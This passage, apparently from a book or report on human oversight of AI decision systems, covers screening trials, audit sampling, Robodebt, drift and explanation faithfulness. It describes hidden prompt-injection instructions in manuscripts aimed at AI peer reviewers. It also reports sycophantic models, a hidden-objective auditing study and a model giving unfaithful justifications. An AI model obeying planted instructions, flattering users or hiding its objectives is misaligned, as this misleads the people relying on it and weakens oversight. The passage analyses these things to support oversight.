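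Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, and they called women back for tests slightly less often in the AI group. More than half of the extra cancers were at an early stage, confined to the milk ducts. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed.

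The Swedish MASAI trial avoided that problem by randomising 105,934 women. Its AI chose how many radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them, so it did more than audit. One radiologist read the examinations it scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with two radiologists, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This showed that the AI-supported system was not much worse, which was the aim, but not that it was better. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and both groups had the same low rate of false alarms.

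*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, adds that AI reduced radiologists' reading by 44%, and that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. That is 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared between screening rounds. The panel considers finding the extra cancers a benefit because most were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. That may be right, but some might never have caused symptoms, and it will take longer follow-up to find out.

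MASAI is strong evidence that a carefully designed mixture of people and AI can do at least as well as two people. It is weaker evidence for independence, because radiologists saw the AI's marks. Replacing one of two readers halves the reading, but *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that in Norway this has only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, since reading a mammogram takes less than a minute.

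### Sending disagreements to another person

At Penda, the person who made a decision also judged the model's objection to it. The hybrid confirmation tree, which Cabitza and colleagues tested, instead has a second person break the tie when the first person and the model disagree.

If h is a person's accuracy, m is the model's, and all errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

h × m + h × (1 − m) × h + (1 − h) × m × h.

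The three terms match the three cases in the earlier calculation for MRI scans. If everyone is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the tree is right 97.2% of the time and needs a second person in 18% of cases. If all errors coincide, nobody disagrees and the tree is right only 90% of the time.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, which contained 41,809 choices about skin cancer, colonoscopies, deepfakes, news headlines, online reviews and rearrests. The study simulated the tree by pairing people who had answered without AI. The tree was more accurate than advice on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. The three it lost all involved fake hotel reviews, which people detected only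 51% of the time, so the tie-breaker's accuracy was close to chance. The least accurate people gained most. The tree required the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

What happened in the disagreements explains the result.

| When the person and the model disagree | Original person, shown the AI's advice | Second person, not shown it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right | Switches to the right answer in 34% of cases | Gives the right answer in 71% |
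| The model is wrong | Keeps the right answer in 80% of cases | Gives the right answer in 47% |

People mostly stuck with their first answer, which helped when the model was wrong and hurt when the model was right. The second column is also a sign that the second person, who broke ties, tended to err on the same cases as the model. If their errors had been independent, the second person would have been right about equally often in both rows.

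At these rates, the tree gains 37 points over advice when the model is right and loses 33 when it is wrong. The tree does better than advice if the model is right in more than about 47% of disagreements. In the ten datasets, the model was right in roughly 62% of them. Only a third of the 140 flags in the benefits office's audit were justified, so by this measure the office should send the files back to the original caseworker until it has a better model or a higher threshold. The rates would differ for trained caseworkers, and an office could measure its own.

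Berger and colleagues suggest using the most skilled staff as tie-breakers, since they would see only the contested cases. In practice, those staff would soon work out that the model had flagged the earlier decision in every file they received. To keep their judgement independent, the office would have to mix in some files on which everyone agreed and hide who had decided what.

### How many of a model's decisions to check

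When a model decides, people usually can't check everything, so they check a random sample. Suppose the model makes mistakes at a rate p. The chance that n randomly chosen decisions contain no mistakes is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean sample would be a surprise, and the office can treat a rate that high as ruled out with 95% confidence. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is

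p ≈ 3/n.

A sample of 30 cases with no mistakes rules out only error rates above about 10%. A mistake-free sample of 300 lowers that limit to about 1%, and one of 3,000 lowers it to 0.1%. If the sample of 300 contains one mistake, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and with three mistakes it is about 2.6%.

Penda's early safety audit shows how little a small sample can establish, even when reviewers find no problems in it. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases from the first version of AI Consult. They couldn't assess one of them and found no unsafe advice in the other 99, which ruled out a rate above about 3%. In the later trial, the panel judged 1.1% of red alerts unsafe and inappropriate, and another 3.1% somewhat so. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the trial used a newer version and the panel reviewed only its most serious alerts. But if the true rate in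 the first version had been 1.1%, a sample of 99 would still have contained no unsafe advice about a third of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every mistake. If she catches only a share d of them, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). An auditor who catches 80% would need to find no mistakes in 375 cases to rule out an error rate above 1%. The office can estimate d by planting known errors among the cases. It should also hide the model's answer until she has recorded her own, because seeing advice first can influence a person's judgment.

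### Which decisions to check

A simple random sample can contain very few of the decisions that matter most. If the invented office lets its model decide every claim and refuse those that score above 0.8, the model refuses 40 people a month, four of them wrongly, and wrongly pays 64. A random sample of 300 claims would contain about 12 refusals, of which probably one would be wrong.

The office would do better to check all 40 refusals and 260 of the 960 payments. This takes the same amount of work and finds all four wrongly refused people in time to pay them. Strydom likewise recommends weighting the sample towards rejections for law firms' intake software.

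A sample weighted like this needs correcting before anyone quotes an overall error rate. Each payment in it represents 960/260, or about 3.7, payments, while each refusal represents only itself. The auditor would expect to find about 17 wrong payments in the sample, which scales up to the true 64. Without the correction, wrong refusals would appear to be 1.3% of all decisions instead of 0.4%.

Where caseworkers accept or reject a model's recommendations, managers tend to examine the rejections because those look unusual. The better reviewer in the earlier example overrode 40 of 1,000 outputs, 30 of them rightly. A manager who checked every override would find her 10 wrong ones but miss the 20 model errors she accepted, which are among the 960 agreements. A random sample of 100 agreements would contain about two of those errors. That is few for the time it takes, but sampling agreements is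 the only way to learn how often the caseworker and the model are wrong together. The confirmation tree also misses these shared errors, because agreed cases never reach the tie-breaker. Screening programmes estimate how common they are by counting interval cancers, which is why MASAI's final results took years longer than its detection rates.

### What a sample misses

Any sample of a practical size is likely to miss rare, serious mistakes. In the AI group of PRAIM, radiologists still read all 154,891 examinations that the AI had tagged normal, and they found 20 cancers. A random sample of 300 of these examinations would have had about a 4% chance of including one. At the average of 39 seconds per examination, one radiologist's reading took about 84 hours for every cancer found. Whether that is worth it depends on what else the radiologists could have done with the time.

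A low overall error rate can also hide a group for whom the model is always wrong. Suppose five claimants in every 1,000 explain themselves in an attached letter, and the model never reads attachments and refuses all five. The error rate from this fault is 0.5%, which is too low for 300 clean cases to rule out, and a sample of 300 would miss all such claimants about 22% of the time. A separate sample of claims with attachments would expose the fault almost at once, but someone has to suspect attachments first. Complaints and appeals are a bad guide to the overall error rate, but they suggest which groups to sample.

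Other mistakes leave no trace in the file. If the cleaner's sister had never written her letter, an auditor with unlimited time would have agreed with the refusal, and only a phone call to the cleaner would have revealed the loan. A sample also describes only the period it came from, so 300 clean cases from March are weak evidence about later decisions if the benefit rules changed in April. And because a sample can include only the claims on the office's list, it misses anyone whom an online eligibility checker turned away before she could apply.

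## What happens when the model is wrong, manipulated or unavailable

No practical audit finds every mistake, so an office also needs to know how much harm a mistake can do before anyone finds it. A wrong refusal takes a few minutes to fix if a caseworker catches it before the letter goes out, but the claimant may lose her home if she has to find the mistake herself and the office takes a year to answer. The harm depends on who could notice the failure, how soon, and whether the office can still put things right. A design may handle some kinds of failure well and others badly.

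### One mistake across a whole caseload

If the benefits office's model can't read attached letters, it makes the same mistake in every claim that depends on one. If the model gives a score or a recommendation, a caseworker who opens the file may still find the letter. If it writes summaries, none of them mentions a letter, so no single summary looks unusual. If it decides claims itself, only the refused claimants are likely to notice. The fault does the least damage if the model audits caseworkers' decisions, because it would only fail to flag some wrong refusals they had already made.

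Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how long such a fault can last. The scheme applied a fixed rule instead of a model fitted to past cases, but a model that repeated one mistake would cause the same kind of harm. A Royal Commission into the scheme, a public inquiry with legal powers, heard 115 witnesses and obtained over 958,000 documents. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the overview of the Commission's report.

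Australian law tied benefits to a person's income in each fortnight. The scheme instead took the total income that an employer had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over the employment period, often a whole year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight for which she claimed.

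The department had compared tax and benefit records for years, but compliance officers used to check the file and contact the recipient, and if necessary the employer, before raising a debt. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year. From September 2016 the automated system sent out 20,000 notices a week, and recipients had to disprove the figures themselves. Pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. Others went online and confirmed their correct annual income without being warned that the system would average it. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

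Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, and by January 2017 newspapers were widely reporting wrong debts. The government did not stop raising debts on averaged income alone until November 2019.

Appeals didn't stop the scheme either, because in practice members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had power only over single cases. They repeatedly set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those claims, didn't appeal, and went on averaging other people's income. Only 0.05% of the unlawful debts reached the tribunal, according to the University of Sydney (2023).

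Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme*, written before the Commission reported, suggests that automation bias was one reason people who recognised the flaws didn't challenge the outputs. Later findings point more to deliberate concealment. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled another department while preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and that a second misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The Ombudsman then reported that the system raised accurate debts, and ministers cited that report for years. The investigation found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it examined.

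IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission as calling the removal of people "a key factor in the harm it did". Removing the officers who used to phone employers did contribute to the harm, since a phone call could have produced the real fortnightly figures. But in a manual version that the department ran in 2015, staff relied on the same tax data when recipients didn't respond. Putting a person back into the process helps only if that person is allowed to look for other evidence and act on it.

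The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. A further settlement in 2025 brought total redress to about A$2.4 billion, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. The budget package that contained the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion. Refunds could undo the debts, but not the bankruptcies of some recipients or the several suicides linked to the scheme.

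The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, including a body to audit automated decisions, access for independent experts to the rules behind them, and a system for bringing significant tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention. The last is inexpensive and addresses the failure most directly, because one successful appeal would warn officials that every similar decision may be wrong.

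IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that the Australian Information Commissioner's office reviewed 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions in October 2025, and that only four disclosed that they did so. The following month the government made it compulsory to use a tool that classifies older people's need for care and that human assessors cannot override. By mid-2026 the health department had received 834 requests for internal review, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, and the Senate had passed a bill to let assessors overrule the tool.

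### Drift

A model can also become wrong because the cases change, which is called drift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert in April 2020. The pandemic had brought in many patients whose fevers didn't come from bacterial sepsis, so the old relationship between fever and sepsis no longer held. It probably helped that the alerts went to clinicians treating these patients, who could see why they were ill.

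Selective automation removes that advantage for most cases. In the invented office, the model pays claims scored below 0.2, refuses those scored 0.95 or above and passes the other 110 to caseworkers. The expected harm is 46 units a month. If a change in the benefit rules makes more people eligible, so that only 60% of the 20 claims scored 0.95 are now ineligible, the model wrongly refuses eight people a month instead of one, and the harm from those refusals rises from 4 units to 32. If instead a new kind of false claim gets low scores, and the number of ineligible people among the 870 lowest-scoring claims rises from 20 to 60, the expected harm rises by 40 units.

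Neither change necessarily affects the files that reach the caseworkers. They still receive 110 files and may decide them as well as before, but the new mistakes are among the claims they never see. In a system that scores claims or recommends decisions, caseworkers who read every file would come across the newly eligible people in their ordinary work.

The two mistakes would come to light at different speeds. Some of the wrongly refused people will appeal within weeks, but people who are wrongly paid won't. Counting the claims in each score band is quick, but it would miss both changes because the scores look the same and only their meaning has changed, so the office has to read the claims themselves. If caseworkers read all 20 automatic refusals from one month, they would expect to find about eight eligible people instead of one, which is a clear difference. If they read a random 5% of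 the low-scoring claims, about 44 files, they would expect to find three ineligible people instead of one, and would need several months to be sure that anything had changed.

The office can pay wrongly refused claimants what it owes them, though that won't cover the debts they ran up in the meantime. Recovering years of wrong payments fairly is harder, as Robodebt showed.

### Manipulated inputs

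People may also alter a model's input to get a better result. A language model receives the office's instructions and the claimant's documents as one run of text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. Someone can exploit this by adding a sentence addressed to the model, in white or microscopic type that a human reader won't see.

Some academics have hidden instructions in their papers to manipulate AI tools used in peer review, the expert assessment of papers before publication. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 preprints that contained such instructions. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked for a recommendation to accept the paper, two asked for both, and three gave a detailed outline of what the review should praise. The list doesn't show whether the instructions got any of the papers published, but *The Emerging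 AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites controlled studies in which hidden instructions raised ratings and reduced the number of weaknesses that AI reviewers reported.

Hidden text can at least be found. Software can compare the words a model receives with the words visible on the page, and an office that finds one example can search its old files for others if it has kept the originals.

Rewording is much harder to deal with. In one study cited in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. In another, researchers repeatedly revised the presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments without changing the evidence. An adviser with access to the benefits office's model could test a dozen versions of a claim in an evening. This needn't be dishonest, but it would favour claimants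 who can afford an adviser. AI reviews also resembled one another more than human reviews did, which suggests that wording that works once may work in every office that uses a similar model.

A hidden instruction in a claim could lower its score, reverse a recommendation or trigger an automatic payment. In a summarising system, it could make the model omit evidence before the caseworker sees anything. A hostile former employer could also hide an instruction in a reference to damage the claim, and the claimant would be no more likely to spot it than the caseworker. Systems in which a model audits decisions resist manipulation best, because the caseworker has already read the file and decided without the model's help, so whoever planted the instruction would have to mislead her as well.

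### Slanted outputs

Even with honest documents, a model may favour one side of a case. One cause is sycophancy, the tendency to give users the answer they seem to want. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, so an office can't rely on staff satisfaction to detect the problem.

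Developers can also fail to notice when a model tells users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. According to the company, its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Users noticed quickly because the flattery was crude. They would be much less likely to notice a summary that put an undeclared deposit first because the caseworker had sounded suspicious.

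A model might also slant its output because of a goal it acquired in training. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. Most offices that rent a model have only the same access as the fourth team. The experiment doesn't show how often models acquire such goals by accident.

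There is better evidence that slanted text changes people's minds. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues had about 300 Americans form opinions and divide a city's budget after talking to a model. Those who talked to a politically biased model moved towards its position, even when that position conflicted with their own party's.

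Both experiments used conversations about politics, so they can't show how much an eight-line summary would influence a trained caseworker. The summary would give her less text to be persuaded by, but she also wouldn't expect it to argue for anything.

A slanted summary is harder to notice than a wrong verdict because there is no single correct summary to compare it with. An investigation can usually settle whether a claimant is eligible, but two honest colleagues would choose different lines from the cleaner's file, so a slant may be visible only as a pattern across many claims. If slanted summaries raised the refusal rate from 4% to 5%, or ten more refusals a month, the office would need about 6,700 claims from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. That is nearly seven months of claims on each side. Altering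 one detail of a file and comparing the two summaries, as Rickman did with gender, is much faster, but someone has to guess which detail matters.

Slanted scores are easier to find if the office knows enough outcomes to check calibration separately for different groups of claimants. An audit can be slanted even if every flag is correct. If the model flags wrong payments but never wrong refusals, caseworkers will gradually learn to refuse more people. A manager who checks the flags will find nothing wrong, and would have to examine the decisions the model didn't flag to detect the slant.

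To repair the harm from slanted summaries, someone has to reread the original files and reopen the decisions. This is possible only if the office has recorded which summary each caseworker saw.

### Loss of skill

The remedies so far depend on staff who can still judge a case without the model. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise industrial plants, explained why automation weakens that ability. Designers leave operators the tasks they couldn't automate, along with the job of taking over when something goes wrong. Operators lose skills they don't use, yet a breakdown calls for more skill than normal running does. Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on what they learned from running it by hand, experience their successors don't have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely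 need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

The best-known medical evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks possible polyps on the screen. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after, when doctors were using it for some patients but not others. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of these unassisted procedures in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

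That would be a large loss in a short time, but the study doesn't prove that AI caused it. The patients before and after differed in sex and use of sedation, and perhaps in other ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for. Zhou also points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) also advised caution about blaming AI alone. The narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence that AI had weakened clinicians' skills and found only this study.

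A later Norwegian trial found no lasting drop in how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
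| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain with AI was statistically significant. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were 7% lower than before it was introduced (95% confidence interval 24% lower to 12% higher). That range excludes the 31% fall in odds that the Polish study estimated, although the two studies measured different things and the Polish estimate was uncertain. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few procedures in the last phase, so the trial provides less evidence about them.

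Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors might become less watchful while they are used to AI's help, then recover once it is gone. If so, a clinic should worry most about using AI for only some patients. A review of 44 randomised trials, cited by Zhou, found adenomas in 44.7% of procedures with AI and 36.7% without. If AI raises the detection rate by 8 points where doctors use it and lowers it by 6 points where they don't, a clinic finds more adenomas overall only if it uses AI in more than about 43% of procedures. This threshold is rough because the two effects come from different groups of patients. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that part of the 8-point gain may come from doctors in the trials doing worse without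 AI.

In a benefits office, each design would weaken a different skill. Caseworkers who always see a score get less practice at estimating, and those who always start from a summary get less practice at finding the important page in a long file. Under selective automation, new staff see only the difficult claims and may never learn what an ordinary one looks like. Auditing by a model preserves the most skill, because caseworkers still do all the work before the model checks it. Nobody will notice the loss while the system is running, so the office has to test for it by having staff decide some claims without help. The Norwegian results give reason to hope that practice restores lost skills, but only in caseworkers who had them to begin with.

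### Outages

An outage is usually the easiest failure to notice because the screen is blank. It is harder to notice when a model audits people's decisions, because a tool that displays only warnings looks the same when its connection has failed as when it has nothing to flag. Penda's green tick was meant to fix a delay, but it also solved this problem.

Whether staff can take over during an outage depends partly on how the office used the time the model saved. A week's 250 claims take about 42 hours at ten minutes each. If the office kept its full-time caseworker to study the 110 difficult claims a month in depth, she could just about cover the week by reading every claim quickly. If it kept only enough staff time to spend ten minutes on each difficult claim, it has 18 hours a month, and the claims from a one-week outage would take more than two months to process.

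The office may do better to pay all 250 claims unread and check them when the model returns than to read them all quickly. With the caseworkers' error rates used earlier, deciding the claims by hand causes an expected 50 units of harm, while paying them all causes 25. This works because most claimants are eligible and a wrong payment does less harm than a wrong refusal. A hospital couldn't do the same, because it can't treat every patient for cancer while its model is unavailable.

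Scoring and summarising systems are the easiest to do without for a few days, since staff still have the files and already make the decisions. Offices need to prepare a little more for losing a recommending system, because caseworkers used to seeing "refuse" may not know how the office weighs wrongful refusals against wrongful approvals. A printed copy of the threshold and the reasons for it would help. Deciding systems are the hardest to do without.

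An office that loses its model may also be unable to borrow help from other offices, because those that rent the same model would lose it at the same time. A shared supplier caused this kind of simultaneous failure in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers worldwide. Tully and colleagues (2025) detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined.

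Robodebt's online system sometimes went down and recipients had trouble uploading documents, according to the inquiry's overview in Tasmanian Times. The department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries. The outages could harm recipients because people who failed to provide details could receive a debt automatically. An office can prevent that harm simply by suspending every deadline while its system is down.

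### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish observed that when an automated system fails, blame often falls on the nearest person, even one who had little control over it. She named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it.

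One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame because she had been looking at a phone, but Uber had decided to rely on one person to watch a car that almost always drove itself. Bainbridge had written 35 years earlier that people can't reliably do this kind of task.

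Caseworkers who use recommending or summarising systems run the same risk of being blamed for the system's errors. If a summary omits the sister's letter and the caseworker refuses the claim, the mistake will look like hers, because her name is on the decision and the office's rules required her to read the whole file. This is so even if her targets gave her no time to read it. When the system makes the decision itself, there is no caseworker to blame, and the burden can fall on the claimant instead, as it did on the Robodebt recipients who had to find payslips from years before.

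Several proposals would move responsibility towards the people who design and buy these systems. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called for "accountability for organisations and individuals developing, deploying or operating AI systems", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. It also recommended changing the law so that former agency heads could face disciplinary findings. The Independent reports that Cassandra Goldie of the Australian Council of Social Service complained in 2025 that those who designed and authorised Robodebt still hadn't answered for it.

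The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. But it covers only death, injury, property damage and data loss, so someone who wrongly lost a benefit payment would get no compensation under it. For protection against that kind of harm, benefit claimants have to rely mainly on the law that governs public decisions.

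A sensible rule is to hold people responsible for the failures they could have prevented. The vendor knew, or could have found out, that its model didn't read attachments. The manager chose how many files each caseworker had to decide in a day. The caseworker is responsible for ignoring a letter she had time to read. Dividing responsibility this way can let everyone blame someone else, as the two Australian departments did. Before the system starts, the office can reduce that risk by naming one senior official who must answer for its errors and has the power to switch it off.

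## What a summary must do to explain an output

A claimant who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know why the model produced its output, and so does the official who has to answer for the refusal. Language models can write fluent reasons for almost any decision, but a text can be accurate, useful and convincing without explaining the output.

### Five texts that offices may offer as explanations

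Suppose the benefits office's model recommends refusing the cleaner's claim, and she asks why. The office could send her any of five texts.

| Text | What the writer works from | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Case summary | The 40-page file | "The bank statement shows a large deposit that the form does not mention" |
| Summary of the model's written reasoning | Notes the model wrote before it answered | "The model compared the deposit with her wages and concluded that she had undeclared income" |
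| Feature weights put into words | Numbers that estimate how much each input moved the score | "The deposit raised the score most, followed by her working hours" |
| The model's answer to "why?" | The file, the recommendation and the question | "I recommended refusal because she did not declare some of her income" |
| Another model's account | Whatever the second model can observe of the first | "This model tends to refuse claims with unexplained deposits" |

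The case summary describes the claim rather than the model's output, so it could have been identical if the model had recommended paying the claimant.

Many current language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A summary of those steps can fail to explain the answer if the steps leave out whatever determined it, or if the summary leaves out some of the steps.

Feature weights are closer to the model's calculation, but someone has to turn them into sentences, and offices may use a language model for this. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, warn that the resulting narrative can over-interpret the numbers, omit some or include invented causes. For example, "The deposit raised the score" might become "she was hiding income", which a feature weight cannot show.

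When the caseworker asks the model "why?", it writes a new text after the recommendation. Asking for the reasons along with the recommendation avoids this delay, but the model may then recommend something different from what it otherwise would have. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking for an explanation can change how accurate a model's answers are.

When one model explains another, its account depends on how much of the other model it can observe. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys research in which one model describes the parts of another. In the best-known study, researchers gave GPT-4 the passages that most strongly activated each small unit of an older model, GPT-2 XL, and had it describe what the unit responded to. They then scored each description by how well a model could use it to predict the unit's activity.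 Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 units had descriptions that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

### Description, justification and explanation

A description reports what is in the file or what the system did. A justification gives reasons that would support an output, whether or not they produced it. An explanation identifies what made the difference to the output.

In the cleaner's case, "her form doesn't mention the deposit" is a description, and "the benefit rules exclude people with undeclared income" is a justification. "The model would have recommended paying her if the deposit had not been there" would be an explanation. The sentence "refused because of an undeclared deposit" could be meant as any of the three, and she can't tell which from the wording.

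An explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually made the difference to the output, and plausible if readers find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse the two. One of their examples is a program that learns to explain a model's decisions by imitating explanations that people have written. Its training doesn't guarantee that what it writes is true of the model. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome when a judge reads it beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that it reflects the model's reasoning.

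People can't detect an unfaithful explanation just by reading it carefully. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful wouldn't need the explanation.

Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions also doesn't show whether they reflect how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the highlighted words more because they look sensible, and so make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. An office that measured only its caseworkers' accuracy would conclude that these explanations worked.

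Jacovi and Goldberg also think faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation, so critics can always find a case where it fails. Knowing how often it fails, and for which kinds of claim, is more useful to an office.

### A refusal for low income

Suppose a bank's published policy requires borrowers to earn at least €24,000 a year. Its model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns €21,000, and a language model summarises the refusal as "income too low". The bank then runs her application twice more, changing one detail each time. The bank's model still refuses the loan when her income is changed to €40,000, but approves it when her postcode is changed to one from across town.

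The summary may justify the refusal, because her income is below the bank's minimum, but it doesn't explain it, because the postcode made the difference. If she believes the letter, she may find a better-paid job, apply again and be refused again. She also won't learn that the bank treats applicants differently by neighbourhood, which can be unlawful discrimination if neighbourhoods differ by ethnicity.

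The justification is also weaker than it looks, because the bank doesn't apply the policy it cites. That policy would require the bank to refuse someone across town who earns €21,000, but the model approves that person.

The adviser needs both tests because causes can combine.

| With a higher income | With a different postcode | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Refused | Income |
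| Refused | Approved | Postcode |
| Approved | Approved | Income and postcode together |
| Refused | Refused | Either one was enough for a refusal, or it was something else |

If each change on its own led to approval, "income too low" would be true but incomplete. If neither did, the adviser could change both details at once. An approval would then show that either detail alone had been enough for a refusal, and another refusal would suggest that something else in the application was responsible.

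Language models can also give different answers to identical inputs, so the adviser may have to repeat each test. If the model approved one application in five at random, a single approval with the new postcode would be weak evidence that the postcode mattered. Three approvals in a row would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

### The argument against taking summaries as explanations

The bank's letter illustrates a general argument:

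1. An explanation of an output must name what made the difference to it.
2. A model generates a summary in a further process, which need not have access to what made the difference.
3. So a summary is not an explanation merely because the model wrote it.

Under this conclusion, a summary can still be an explanation, as it would have been if the letter had named the postcode. Someone only has to establish this by means other than asking who wrote the text. Critics can still object to either premise.

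### Is prediction enough?

One objection to the first premise is that people mostly want to know what a model will do, so an account that lets them predict its behaviour should be enough. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) build their measure of faithfulness on this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They count an explanation as faithful to the extent that it helps readers predict the model's answers in similar cases.

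Whether that is enough depends on which predictions the reader needs. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the bank, 200 of them from the postcode that its model refuses. Of those 200, 180 earn less than €24,000, and so do 40 of the other 800. Someone who believed that the model refuses people with low incomes would predict its decision correctly for 940 of the 1,000 applicants. That may be accurate enough for a manager who needs to estimate next month's refusals. But the theory is no use to the applicant, who wants to know what would happen if one detail of her application changed. It wrongly implies that a change in income could alter the decision and that a change of postcode would not.

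An account that correctly predicted the effect of each such change would have to identify what makes the difference, so this form of the objection supports the first premise. Mayne and colleagues use a test that is nearly as demanding, asking for predictions about real cases that differ from the original in at most two features. In their study, models' accounts of their own answers removed 11–37% of the prediction errors, although 5–15% of the accounts misled every predictor.

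One of their examples resembles the bank's letter. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle justified the first answer but couldn't have explained it, since following it would have meant letting the car continue in the second case too.

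### Does a claimant need a cause or a justification?

Another objection is that someone contesting a decision may need a justification more than a cause. If the cleaner appeals, the tribunal will want to know whether she is eligible under the benefit rules, and what caused the model's output may be irrelevant. If the refusal letter gives undeclared income as the ground, she knows what to disprove. She can send her sister's letter again and win, even if something else caused the output.

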